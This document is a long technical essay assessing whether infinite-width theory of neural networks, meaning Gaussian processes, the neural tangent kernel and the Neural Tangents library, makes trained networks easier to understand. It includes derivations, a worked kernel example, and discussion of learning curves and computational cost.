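# Does infinite-width theory make trained neural networks easier to understand?

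## What was claimed, and what would count as opening the black box?

Infinite-width theory is the mathematical study of how artificial neural networks behave as their layers grow wider without bound. In that limit, some networks become simple enough that mathematicians can write an exact formula for what they will do after training, which nobody can do for the ordinary networks that classify photographs or produce text. The approach dates to 1994, when Radford Neal of the University of Toronto asked what a random network with one hidden layer becomes at infinite width. Two groups extended his answer to deep networks in 2017, and by the end of 2018 several more had extended it to networks that learn from data, as Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery of Deep Learning* (2021) recounts.

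In March 2020, Google researchers Schoenholz and Novak published *Fast and Easy Infinitely Wide Networks with Neural Tangents*, which announced a free software library for computing with infinitely wide networks. They also made a broad claim for the theory, writing that increasing the width of deep networks "results in more regular behavior, and makes them easier to understand". They said insights from the infinite case "frequently carry over" to finite networks, so researchers could use infinitely wide networks both to study deep learning and as models in their own right. They ended by inviting readers to try the library and "help us open the black box of deep learning".

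The same post begins with three open questions. Why do deep networks generalise so well to examples outside their training data, when they have far more adjustable numbers than they seem to need? How do a network's architecture, training and performance depend on one another? How can one extract salient features from a trained model? The post's two worked examples deal with training and performance, and neither extracts features. One follows a group of networks as they learn a curve, and the other compares three designs of image classifier.

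Some researchers have made more cautious claims, and others bolder ones. *Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), the research paper behind the post, calls infinite-width networks useful theoretical tools. Much of what it offers is saved labour, since deriving the formulas by hand could take weeks or months for each architecture. The abstract of a Fields Institute talk, *Understanding infinite width neural networks*, describes wide networks as becoming "easier to analyze theoretically", which is a weaker claim than that they become easier to understand. On the Alignment Forum, a website for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, the post *Recent progress in the theory of neural networks* credits the field with "an arguably complete understanding" of initialisation and training in one infinite-width limit. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent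 Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that a related result, which he does not confine to wide networks, "greatly enhances the interpretability of deep network weights".

### Networks, kernels and features

A neural network is a function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear curve. Neurons are arranged in layers, and those between the input and output are called hidden layers. A network's width is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and its depth is the number of layers. The weights and other adjustable numbers are called the network's parameters. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, had about 60 million parameters.

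Training starts from random weights (random initialisation). An algorithm called gradient descent then repeatedly measures the network's error on the training examples, works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Each step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the parameters, $L$ is the error and $\eta$ is the step size. Two runs on the same data from different random weights generally produce different networks, and a collection of such networks is called an ensemble. Practitioners average an ensemble's predictions to get better ones and use the disagreement among its members as a measure of uncertainty, though training so many networks takes a lot of computation.

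Kernel machines are an older and simpler kind of learning model. A kernel is a function $K(x, x')$ that takes two inputs and returns a score for how similar they are. To predict the output for a new input $x$, a kernel machine compares $x$ with every training example $x_i$ and adds up the scores, using coefficients $a_i$ that it has fitted to the training data:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i)$$

The score can stand in for a comparison of much longer descriptions. Suppose two numbers describe an animal, the size of its snout and the size of its ears, and no straight line on a chart of the two separates cats from dogs. Adding products of the two numbers as extra coordinates may make it possible to separate them. The kernel $K(x, x') = (x_1x'_1 + x_2x'_2)^2$ equals the inner product (multiply matching coordinates, then add) of the longer descriptions $(x_1^2, \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2, x_2^2)$, so we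 can compare these descriptions without computing them. For the animals $(1,2)$ and $(3,1)$, the kernel formula gives $(3+2)^2 = 25$, and the inner product gives $9 + 12 + 4 = 25$. Some kernels do this for descriptions with infinitely many coordinates. A kernel machine also needs no random starting point, so its results are easier to reproduce than a network's.

The word "feature" is more ambiguous. In the cat-and-dog example it means a coordinate of the description. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to find the features and algorithms inside trained networks, use the word differently and disagree about its meaning. The Alignment Forum post *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* distinguishes the official definition from the one people use in practice. Officially, features are the basic units of the algorithm that a network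 carries out. In practice, a feature is a salient property of the input that the network represents internally, and researchers can alter that representation to change the network's behaviour in a sensible way.

The post illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary model that sorts twenty pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One account of its hidden layer has two features, redness and cubeness. Another has four, one for each kind of object, and a third lists the twenty pictures. All three can describe the same behaviour.

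Theorists of wide networks often set a weaker standard. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that the definition of "feature learning" is disputed, but that everyone agrees it requires at least that the hidden neurons' outputs for a given input, called activations, change from their values at initialisation. A network can meet that condition without anyone knowing what the changed activations represent.

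### From width to understanding

The reasoning in the 2020 post has four steps, and a reader could accept some of them and reject others.

Schoenholz and Novak describe a specific way in which wider networks are more regular. If many copies of a network have different random weights and receive the same input, the distribution of their outputs approaches a Gaussian bell curve as the width grows. A mean and a variance then describe the whole distribution at that input. This describes the population of networks, and any single network's output can still be far from the mean.

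If a system behaves regularly, we can calculate its behavior. Infinite-width theory borrows its approach from physics, where studying limiting cases can simplify a problem, as Yasaman Bahri of Google told Quanta Magazine. Simon and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles and then apply to ordinary containers of gas. The law relates pressure, volume and temperature, so physicists can use it without tracking individual molecules.

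One step in the argument is that we understand whatever we can calculate. I think most readers who see this step on its own would agree that it is the least secure, because in one sense we can already calculate what an ordinary network does.

 

Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in deep learning, so the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information. Anyone can run a trained network and see its output. Infinite-width theory adds a formula for computing the prediction from the training data without training a network. Quanta Magazine is referring to the lack of such a formula when it calls a deep network "something of a black box".

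Having the formula may not amount to understanding the network. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, so a kernel machine's prediction for one new photograph is a weighted sum of 50,000 similarity scores. The sum is exact, but no person could take it in. Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, still has a good reason for starting with kernels. He told Communications of the ACM that they are the simpler model, and that people who cannot understand them cannot understand neural networks either. But understanding kernels may not be enough to understand neural networks.

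Another claim is that what holds in the infinite-width limit also holds for finite trained models. The post qualifies this only with "frequently" and doesn't explain when. Simon and colleagues use the name Discretization Hypothesis for the general belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a grid of points approximates a continuous flow in a computer simulation. They concede that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it, and they say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that no other method could deliver. Chiyuan Zhang of Google told Quanta Magazine in 2021 that "some dots" still needed connecting between kernels and practical networks. In the Google group's follow-up, *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found that kernels beat finite fully connected networks, the plainest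 design, but did worse than finite convolutional networks, the design common in image recognition. There is also more than one infinite-width limit, depending on how the starting weights shrink as the width grows.

### Four kinds of understanding

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats understanding a network as being able to predict its behaviour. This standard is useful because an explanation can fail to meet it, but it doesn't specify which behaviour must be predicted. The 2020 claim could be true of a network's training outcomes, generalisation, individual predictions or internal mechanism, and each needs its own test.

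Understanding training outcomes means knowing what training produces on average when the architecture, data and training procedure are fixed and only the starting weights are random. A theory meets this standard if it gives the mean and spread of the predictions from an ensemble of such networks without training them. Novak and colleagues ran a small test of this. They trained one hundred networks, with hidden layers 2,048 neurons wide, on points drawn from a sine curve with added noise. They then compared the networks' mean prediction, and a band of two standard deviations around it, with the mean and band from the infinite-width formula. They report "excellent agreement", both for the predictions and for the fall in error during training. This is about as favourable a case as one could choose, because the input is a single number and the layers are very wide. Photographs or text would be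 a harder test.

The post's first question is about generalisation. Older statistical theory suggests that a model with too many parameters will fit chance patterns in its training data and fail on new examples. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that networks such as AlexNet can fail this way when researchers manipulate the training data. The same networks, trained by the same algorithm on unaltered data, generalised well. An explanation therefore has to take account of the data as well as the network and the algorithm.

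To pass the test, a theory must predict, from the architecture and the data, how large the error on new examples will be and which parts of a task the network will learn first. Simon and colleagues describe a case where the learning order has been solved. Deep linear networks, whose neurons have no nonlinearity, learn the strongest correlations between input and output before the weaker ones. Fitting a curve to past measurements would not pass the test. For example, researchers have known for years that the error of large networks falls along a smooth power law as data, computing power and network size grow, but no theory can reliably derive the exponents of that law in realistic settings.

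A doctor using diagnostic software instead wants to know why it flagged a particular scan. The average of an ensemble of networks is little help, because the hospital runs only one. Sharkey and colleagues likewise distinguish why a model made a particular decision from how it solves a whole class of problems. If the network's prediction is a kernel sum over training examples, one could answer the doctor by listing the examples that contributed most to it. Domingos describes a kernel machine in this sense as memorising its data and predicting by similarity. Dividing responsibility for an output among training examples is called data attribution.

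An explanation of a single prediction must pass two tests. First, it must track the network's actual outputs over many inputs, including mistakes. Agreement on outputs alone is weak evidence, because two models can give the same answer by relying on different training examples. The explanation must therefore also track how the outputs change when the training data changes. If it attributes a result to forty training scans, deleting those scans and retraining should change the result by roughly the predicted amount. Retraining from new random weights also changes the result, so the comparison needs an average over several runs.

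The third question in the post concerns internal mechanism, meaning the features a network uses and the steps by which it turns them into an output. Simon and colleagues expect a mathematical theory of training to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself, and they compare its relation to mechanistic interpretability with that of physics to biology. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2025, researchers had not yet linked interpretability to the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which describes training in one infinite-width limit.

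One test of a claimed mechanism is to recover features or an algorithm already known to be in the network, but few networks allow this. According to *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*, the only features that anyone can definitely call true units of computation come from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, and even those took several attempts to identify. In a small network that had learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock), researchers checked every possible input and concluded that one part of the network multiplied sines and cosines together. This described the behaviour well but did not explain how the network multiplied them. A later hypothesis was that the network approximated $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ and took the difference, which equals $xy$. Later still, researchers found that it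 was approximating a trigonometric integral.

The other test is to intervene on the network by changing the supposed feature and seeing whether the output changes as the account predicts. This can distinguish between accounts that fit the same behaviour. If the model of eggs and cubes uses redness as a variable, the same change to its activations should turn "blue egg" into "red egg" and "blue cube" into "red cube". If it stores four separate objects, we have no reason to expect a single change to do both.

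## Why does a network become easier to calculate as it gets wider?

A wide network is easier to calculate because its training depends on averages over its neurons, and an average over very many random neurons hardly varies from one network to the next. A network with one hidden layer and one output is enough to show this. For an input $x$ it computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$$

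Here $n$ is the width, $\phi$ is the nonlinear curve, and $w_i$ and $a_i$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron $i$. Before training, each $a_i$ and each entry of each $w_i$ is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ keeps the output about the same size at any width.

### Before training

For a fixed input $x$, each neuron adds a random amount $a_i\phi(w_i\cdot x)$ to the sum. These amounts are independent, have the same distribution, and average zero because $a_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. By the central limit theorem, the sum of $n$ such amounts, divided by $\sqrt n$, approaches a Gaussian as $n$ grows, whatever the distribution of a single amount, as long as its variance is finite.

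The outputs for two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ are correlated, since the same random weights act on both. To find their covariance, multiply the two sums together and average over the weights. Every product that mixes two different neurons averages zero, which leaves

$$\Sigma(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')\right]$$

A random function is a Gaussian process if its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The infinitely wide random network is one, so it is called a neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Its kernel, $\Sigma$, is large for two inputs that strongly activate the same random neurons.

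*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proves the same for deep networks, layer by layer. Once one layer is infinitely wide, the inputs to the next layer's neurons are independent Gaussians with a known covariance, so the formula above gives the covariance one layer further up. The calculation starts from the inner products of the network's inputs and repeats this step once per layer, without using the value of any individual weight.

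### How training moves the outputs

Let $p$ be the list of all the network's weights, and measure the error on the training examples $(x_j, y_j)$ by the squared loss $\frac12\sum_j (f(x_j)-y_j)^2$. If the steps of gradient descent are very small, we can treat training as continuous motion in time $t$:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\sum_j \left(f(x_j)-y_j\right)\nabla_p f(x_j)$$

The output for any input $x$ changes only because the weights change, so by the chain rule

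$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \nabla_p f(x)\cdot\frac{dp}{dt} = -\sum_j \left[\nabla_p f(x)\cdot\nabla_p f(x_j)\right]\left(f(x_j)-y_j\right)$$

The inner product in square brackets is the tangent kernel, $K(x,x_j)$. It is large when the weight changes that would raise the output for $x_j$ would also raise the output for $x$. If the output for $x_j$ is too low, training raises it, and the output for $x$ rises too, in proportion to $K(x,x_j)$. For the training examples themselves, we can stack the outputs into a vector $\mathbf f$, the labels into a vector $\mathbf y$ and the scores into a square matrix $K$, and write

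$$\frac{d\mathbf f}{dt} = -K(\mathbf f-\mathbf y)$$

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) derives this equation by simple differentiation, and it holds for networks of any width. But it is of little use for prediction in a narrow network, because $K$ depends on the random starting weights and then changes as the weights move. Finding $K$ partway through training would require training the network to that point.

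### Why the kernel stays fixed

For the one-hidden-layer network, the derivative of the output with respect to $a_i$ is $\phi(w_i\cdot x)/\sqrt n$, and with respect to $w_i$ it is $a_i\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\,x/\sqrt n$. Multiplying these derivatives for two inputs and adding them up gives

$$K_n(x,x') = \frac1n\sum_i \phi(w_i\cdot x)\phi(w_i\cdot x') \;+\; (x\cdot x')\,\frac1n\sum_i a_i^2\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\phi'(w_i\cdot x')$$

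Both sums are averages over $n$ independent neurons. By the law of large numbers each approaches its expected value as $n$ grows, so the starting kernel is no longer random:

$$K(x,x') = \Sigma(x,x') + (x\cdot x')\,\mathbb{E}_w\left[\phi'(w\cdot x)\phi'(w\cdot x')\right]$$

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is the sum of the NNGP kernel $\Sigma$, which comes from training the outgoing weights $a_i$, and a term that comes from training the hidden layer's incoming weights.

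Training a wide network barely changes $K$, because each weight moves very little. Every derivative above carries a factor of $1/\sqrt n$, so each weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt n$ while training removes an error of ordinary size. With 10,000 neurons, a weight whose typical size is 1 moves by about 0.01. This changes the output by the movement times the derivative, or about $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$. Under gradient descent these changes reinforce one another, so ten thousand of them add up to about 1, which is enough to fit a label. $K$ is an average, so changes in its terms don't accumulate in this way. If every term changes by about 1%, $K$ changes by about 1% or less, and at infinite width it doesn't change at all.

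The activation of each hidden neuron barely changes during training either. Jacot and colleagues point out that the hidden layers still take part in learning, because many tiny changes have a sizeable joint effect, which the extra term in $K$ measures.

The blog post *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel* animates the weights between two hidden layers during training. Some changes are visible at width 10, but at widths 100 and 1,000 the weights appear not to move. The post also derives the condition for this behaviour, which is that the gradient must hardly change over the distance the weights have to travel. Making the network wider is one way to meet this condition. Another, which the post takes from Chizat and Bach, is to multiply the model's output by a large constant, with its starting output set to zero. This works at any width and for models that aren't neural networks. Whether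 the kernel stays fixed therefore depends on how the output is scaled as well as on width, and other scalings give infinitely wide networks whose features change during training.

There is an equivalent description in terms of the weights. If they stay close to their starting values $p_0$, a straight-line approximation is accurate:

$$f(x,p) \approx f(x,p_0) + \nabla_p f(x,p_0)\cdot(p-p_0)$$

This approximation is the tangent that gives the kernel its name. It is linear in the weights but usually still curved in the input, so it can fit complicated functions. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that this linear model describes training exactly at infinite width. In effect, the gradients at the network's random starting point serve as an enormous list of fixed features, and training only determines how much of each to use.

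Sources disagree about how easily the infinite-width limit breaks. The tutorial *Infinite Widths Part II* calls it very brittle and says that a different loss, large learning rates or penalties on large weights break it. Lee and colleagues found that finite networks agreed with their linear versions across several architectures, optimisation methods and loss functions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as breaking. With a different loss, the theorem of Jacot and colleagues still implies that the kernel stays fixed for a limited training time, provided the total push on the outputs stays bounded, but the equation for $\mathbf f$ is no longer linear and no longer has a simple solution. A penalty on large weights disrupts the limit more, since it can shrink every weight by the same fraction however wide the network is.

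### The solution, and what the network learns first

With $K$ constant, the training equation has a textbook solution:

$$\mathbf f(t) = \mathbf y + e^{-Kt}\left(\mathbf f(0)-\mathbf y\right)$$

Substituting this into the equation for a new input $x$ and adding up all the changes from the start of training to the end gives the final prediction. If every output is zero at the start, it is

$$f(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,\mathbf y$$

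where $X$ is the set of training inputs, $K(x,X)$ is the row of scores between $x$ and each of them, and $K(X,X)$ is the matrix of scores among them. This is a kernel machine, with the entries of $K(X,X)^{-1}\mathbf y$ as its coefficients. The formula needs the matrix to have an inverse. Jacot and colleagues prove that it does when the training inputs are distinct and of length one, the network has at least one hidden layer and the nonlinearity isn't a polynomial. In that case training drives the training error to zero for any labels whatever, including random ones.

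A fixed $K$ lets us follow training in terms of the outputs alone. This accounts for much of the simplification, because the error is a simple, bowl-shaped function of the outputs but a complicated function of the weights.

The exponential also gives the order in which the network learns different patterns. An eigenvector $v$ of $K$ is a pattern of values across the training examples that $K$ only rescales, so that $Kv=\lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue. The part of the error that lies along $v$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues quickly, but may need far longer than any practical training run to learn those with small ones.

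Jacot and colleagues used a network of width 10,000 to approximate the infinite-width limit and found that the kernel's three largest eigenvalues on 512 handwritten digits from MNIST were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue was nearly constant across the images, so such a network corrects its average output about 42 times faster than it learns the next pattern. They also trained networks on a target that differed from their starting output only along the 0.00108 pattern. In the limit, the outputs should move to the target in a straight line, and wider networks stayed closer to that line. Narrow networks also appeared to learn faster than wide ones, perhaps because their kernel grew during training.

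The network learns patterns with small eigenvalues last, and these are often noise, so the theory gives a reason for the common practice of stopping training early. The eigenvectors depend on the inputs and the architecture, not the labels, so one can work out in advance which patterns a network will learn first.

A drawback is that the limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the scale of the starting weights. Two networks of the same design might train on the same photographs, one to recognise dog breeds and the other to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. In this limit, both would use the same similarity scores, and all their differences would come from the labels.

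### A calculation with two training examples

ReLU, a common nonlinearity, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose all inputs have length one, and let $\theta$ be the angle between two of them. The derivative of ReLU is 1 when a neuron is active and 0 when it isn't, so the expectation in the hidden-layer term of $K$ is just the chance that a random neuron is active for both inputs, $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$. The NNGP kernel works out as $\Sigma(\theta) = (\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta)/(2\pi)$. Since $x\cdot x'=\cos\theta$, the two parts combine into

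$$K(\theta) = \frac{\sin\theta + 2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}$$

An input has a score of 1 with itself, and two inputs at right angles have a score of $1/(2\pi)$, or 0.159.

Now take two training inputs at 90°, a positive example with label $+1$ and a negative example with label $-1$. The kernel matrix is

$$K(X,X)=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.159\\ 0.159 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvectors are the pattern in which both examples have the same value, with eigenvalue 1.159, and the pattern in which they have opposite values, with eigenvalue 0.841. The labels here match the second pattern exactly, so the error shrinks as $e^{-0.841t}$ and falls to one per cent of its starting size at about $t=5.5$. If both labels had been $+1$, the error would have reached that level at about $t=4.0$. Raising one output also raises the other slightly, which speeds up training when the labels agree and slows it when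 they differ.

A test input lies between them, 30° from the positive example and 60° from the negative one. Its kernel scores are 0.801 and 0.471. Because the labels are an eigenvector, applying the inverse matrix just divides them by 0.841, which gives coefficients of $+1.189$ and $-1.189$. The prediction is therefore

$$1.189\times0.801 - 1.189\times0.471 \approx 0.95 - 0.56 = 0.39$$

This looks like a good explanation. The output is positive because the test input is closer to the positive example. The two numbers are the contributions from each example, and they add up exactly to the prediction.

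If the positive example had never been in the training data, the prediction would be $-0.47$, which is lower by 0.86, not 0.95. The two numbers differ because the coefficients come from inverting the whole matrix, so each one depends on both examples. We could also split the prediction by labels, which is equally correct but answers a third question. The formula is linear in $\mathbf y$, and multiplying it out gives $0.75\,y_+ - 0.35$ when the negative label stays at $-1$.

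| How to measure an example's share | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Its term in the kernel sum | +0.95 | −0.56 |
| The share due to its label | +0.75 | −0.35 |
| The effect of including it in the training data | +0.86 | −0.41 |

The kernel-sum split is also sensitive to the choice of kernel. If we freeze the hidden layer, start from zero output again and use $\Sigma$ in place of $K$, the prediction hardly changes, at 0.40, but its two terms become $+1.29$ and $-0.89$. By that measure, the two models rely on the data quite differently. However, the shares due to the labels are almost the same in both models, at about $+0.76$ and $-0.37$ with the frozen layer.

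So the split explains the prediction in a limited sense. If we accept the kernel as the measure of similarity, the split shows exactly how the answer follows from the training examples, and we can use the same formula to calculate the effect of deleting or relabelling an example without retraining. It doesn't show which property of the test input made it resemble the positive example. That doesn't matter in this toy problem, where the only property is an angle, but most people would want to know the property if the inputs were photographs.

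### One network is a single draw

The prediction of 0.39 assumed that the network's output was zero everywhere before training. A real network starts as a random function $f_0$, and Jacot and colleagues give the result for that case:

$$f(x) = K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}\mathbf y + \left[f_0(x) - K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the remaining effect of the random initialization. It is zero at the training inputs, where every network in the ensemble fits the labels, and Gaussian with mean zero elsewhere. So 0.39 is the average output over an ensemble of infinitely wide networks, and each network's output is a single draw from a Gaussian centered on that average.

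Greater width does not remove this spread. As $n$ grows, the kernel stops being random, but the starting function remains random because the NNGP has the same variance at any width. In the two-example problem, the NNGP covariances give the leftover term a standard deviation of about 0.23 at the test input. Roughly two-thirds of the networks would give an output between 0.16 and 0.62, and about 4 per cent would give a negative one. Those networks have the same infinite width, training data and perfect fit as the rest, but they put the test input in the opposite class, which the split into $+0.95$ and $-0.56$ does not explain.

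All networks in the ensemble have the same kernel, so they differ only in their starting functions. Anyone who recorded a network's outputs at the training inputs and the test input before training could put them into the formula and calculate that network's final answer. Another option is to build the network so that the leftover term disappears. *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel* suggests subtracting a copy of the untrained network from the output, and Arora and colleagues multiply the output by a small constant.

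With that adjustment, Arora and colleagues prove that a single finite ReLU network, if wide enough, comes as close as we like to the kernel prediction at a given test input, with high probability over its starting weights. The required width grows polynomially with several quantities, including the number of training examples and the inverse of the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue. The theorem doesn't give the polynomial explicitly, so we can't use it to determine whether a width of 2,048 is enough for a particular dataset.

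Jacot and colleagues checked the predicted distribution on a small problem. They trained ten networks at each of two widths, 50 and 1,000, on four points on a circle, and plotted the networks' outputs against the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the limiting Gaussian. The mean and spread looked close to the theory at both widths. However, four training points is a very easy case, and ten networks give only a rough idea of a distribution.

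### The Neural Tangents library

The software that Schoenholz and Novak announced in 2020 automates these calculations for deeper and more complicated designs. A user describes an architecture by combining standard layers, and the library returns three functions. The first draws random starting weights for a finite network, the second computes that network's output, and the third takes two batches of inputs and returns the infinite network's NNGP and NTK scores between them. Given training inputs and labels, a prediction routine then returns the mean and covariance of the ensemble's outputs on new inputs, at any point during training or at the end.

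Novak and colleagues wrote a library with a rule for each type of layer. Where a finite network applies a layer to activations, the library applies a matching operation to the kernels. For a layer of plain weighted sums, the rule rescales the NNGP kernel and adds a constant, then adds the rescaled old NTK to that result to get the new NTK. Only some nonlinearities have an exact rule. For other designs, the library can estimate the kernel by averaging over many random finite networks. The closed-form predictions require the squared loss, and for other losses the library solves the training equation numerically.

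What comes back for the infinite network is a set of similarity scores and predictions. There are no trained neurons to look at.

In the sine-curve demonstration, Schoenholz and Novak computed the infinite ensemble in five lines of code without training any networks, while the finite ensemble took a hundred training runs. The two matched closely, which is good evidence that the formulas describe the population of networks on that problem. The comparison used only the mean and variance, so it doesn't test whether the formulas predict what any one of the hundred networks would do. Novak and colleagues later offered a rule of thumb that plain fully connected networks generally agree very well with their linear approximation by width 512. For a new model, they advised starting with a wide network, a small dataset and a small learning rate.

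The advice about small datasets also makes sense because the memory and computing time required grow quickly with the number of examples. The kernel matrix has one entry for every pair of training examples, so doubling the data quadruples its size. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it has 2.5 billion entries and takes up about 20 gigabytes at double precision. The time needed to invert it by the usual direct method grows with the cube of the number of examples.

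For image networks, computing the kernel entries can take longer than inverting the matrix. Many such networks end with pooling, which averages the activations over all positions in the image. With pooling, the library must compare every position in one image with every position in the other to calculate a single entry. For CIFAR-10, that is about a million comparisons per layer, compared with about a thousand without pooling. Novak and colleagues timed a 21-layer network on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor at 2.7 milliseconds per entry with pooling and 0.005 milliseconds without. At those speeds, computing half the entries of the CIFAR-10 training matrix and filling in the rest by symmetry would take about 39 days with pooling and a little over an hour and a half without. Predicting the label of one new photograph requires a kernel entry for every training image, which would take more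 than two minutes with pooling.

In practice, people spread the work over many processors. For three other image architectures, Novak and colleagues report totals of 316, 330 and 508 GPU-hours to compute the kernel over all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. A dataset ten times as large would need a hundred times as much computation, whereas the computation for one training pass through an ordinary network grows only in proportion to the data. A wide network is easier to calculate in the sense that a formula exists for it, but on a large dataset, evaluating that formula can take more computation than training the network would.

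More than a hundred papers have used the library, according to its documentation, but Google no longer appears to maintain it. A May 2025 record from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the GitHub repository as archived, meaning read-only, and dates the last change to 1 March 2024. The newest version on Google's *Releases* page is 0.6.5, a maintenance release. Researchers can still use the code in 2026 because it is public under an open licence, but they can't rely on Google to fix bugs or add new kinds of layer.

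## How far do trained finite networks follow the fixed-kernel theory?

The NTK formulas are exact only at infinite width. How well they describe trained networks, which are all finite, depends on the quantity being predicted. They have been most accurate for averages, in particular for how the error on new examples falls as the training set grows.

### Predicting test error from the kernel

A wide network learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first. These patterns also determine how well it does on new inputs, provided we define them over all possible inputs and not just the training examples. Each pattern is an eigenfunction $\phi_i$ of the kernel $K$, meaning that averaging $K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')$ over random inputs $x'$ gives $\lambda_i\phi_i(x)$, a rescaled copy of $\phi_i$. We can write any target function as a sum of eigenfunctions, $f=\sum_i v_i\phi_i$, where $v_i^2$ measures how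 much of the target lies in $\phi_i$.

Sollich worked out in 2001 how to estimate a kernel machine's expected test error from the eigenvalues and the shares. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan connected the result to wide neural networks in 2020 and 2021. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give a simpler derivation. Their main quantity is the learnability of an eigenfunction, which is roughly the fraction of it that the kernel machine recovers from $n$ training examples:

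$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}$$

The number $\kappa$ is the same for every eigenfunction, and it takes whatever value makes the learnabilities add up to $n$. Each new training example therefore adds exactly one unit of learnability to the total. No kernel can be good at everything, because a larger share for one eigenfunction leaves less for the others. The expected squared error on new examples is

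$$E = \frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\left(\sum_i (1-L_i)^2\,v_i^2 + \varepsilon^2\right)$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of any noise in the labels. The bracket contains the noise and the part of the target that the machine has failed to learn. The factor in front is greater than 1 and measures overfitting.

Suppose a kernel has one eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, ten with eigenvalue 0.1 and a hundred with eigenvalue 0.01. With 60 noiseless training examples, $\kappa$ is about 0.01, the three learnabilities are 0.99, 0.91 and 0.50, and the overfitting factor is about 2.3. Always answering zero would give an error of 1. The expected error is about 0.02 if the target is one of the ten middle eigenfunctions and about 0.58, roughly thirty times as large, if it is one of the hundred weak ones.

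The formula also implies that, with very few examples, the machine fits weak eigenfunctions as if they were strong ones, and its error on the weak ones rises above 1 before it falls. In this example, that happens for every eigenfunction with an eigenvalue below 0.185, which is all of them except the first.

To test the formula, Simon, Dickens and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons on three artificial problems and two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report good agreement between predicted and measured error in every case, based on plots. When they repeated one experiment with narrower networks, the theory still worked at a width of 20. This is surprising for an infinite-width theory, although the problems were small. The formula is also not a theorem, because its derivation replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian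 ones, which they justify by showing that it works in experiments.

The same paper uses the formula to explain why a network's test error hardly depends on the size of its training set early in training, as Nakkiran and colleagues noticed in 2020. For a kernel machine, stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty on fitting the labels too closely. At first this penalty alone determines $\kappa$, so extra examples don't help, but later the number of examples determines it and longer training doesn't help. In the paper, the error curves for an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 have the same shape as those for a kernel machine on MNIST. This is fairly weak evidence, because the model and the dataset both differ and the kernel curves don't give the image network's actual error.

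Researchers call the error formula the omniscient risk estimator because it requires full knowledge of the data distribution and the target function. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, getting the eigenvalues and shares required a large labelled sample. So the formula explains why some tasks need more data than others, but it is less useful for predicting error from only a description of the task.

### Learning curves from raw data

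Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, removed part of this difficulty. They found an approximate formula for the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions that uses only the variances and correlations of the raw inputs. The formula applies to kernels whose values don't change when all the inputs are rotated together, which include the NTKs of fully connected networks but not those of convolutional ones.

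The first step is to find the directions in which the data vary most (the principal components) and their variances $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$. The eigenfunctions are then approximately Hermite polynomials in these directions, a standard family of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another on Gaussian data. The eigenvalue of a polynomial of degree $k$ is a constant $c_k$, which depends on the kernel, times one factor of $\gamma_i$ for each time direction $i$ occurs in the polynomial. For example, if the variances are 0.2 and 0.01 and the constants are all 1, a linear function of the first direction has eigenvalue 0.2, a quadratic function of it has $0.2^2=0.04$, and a linear function of the second direction has 0.01. The kernel therefore learns the quadratic function of the first direction before the linear function of the second.

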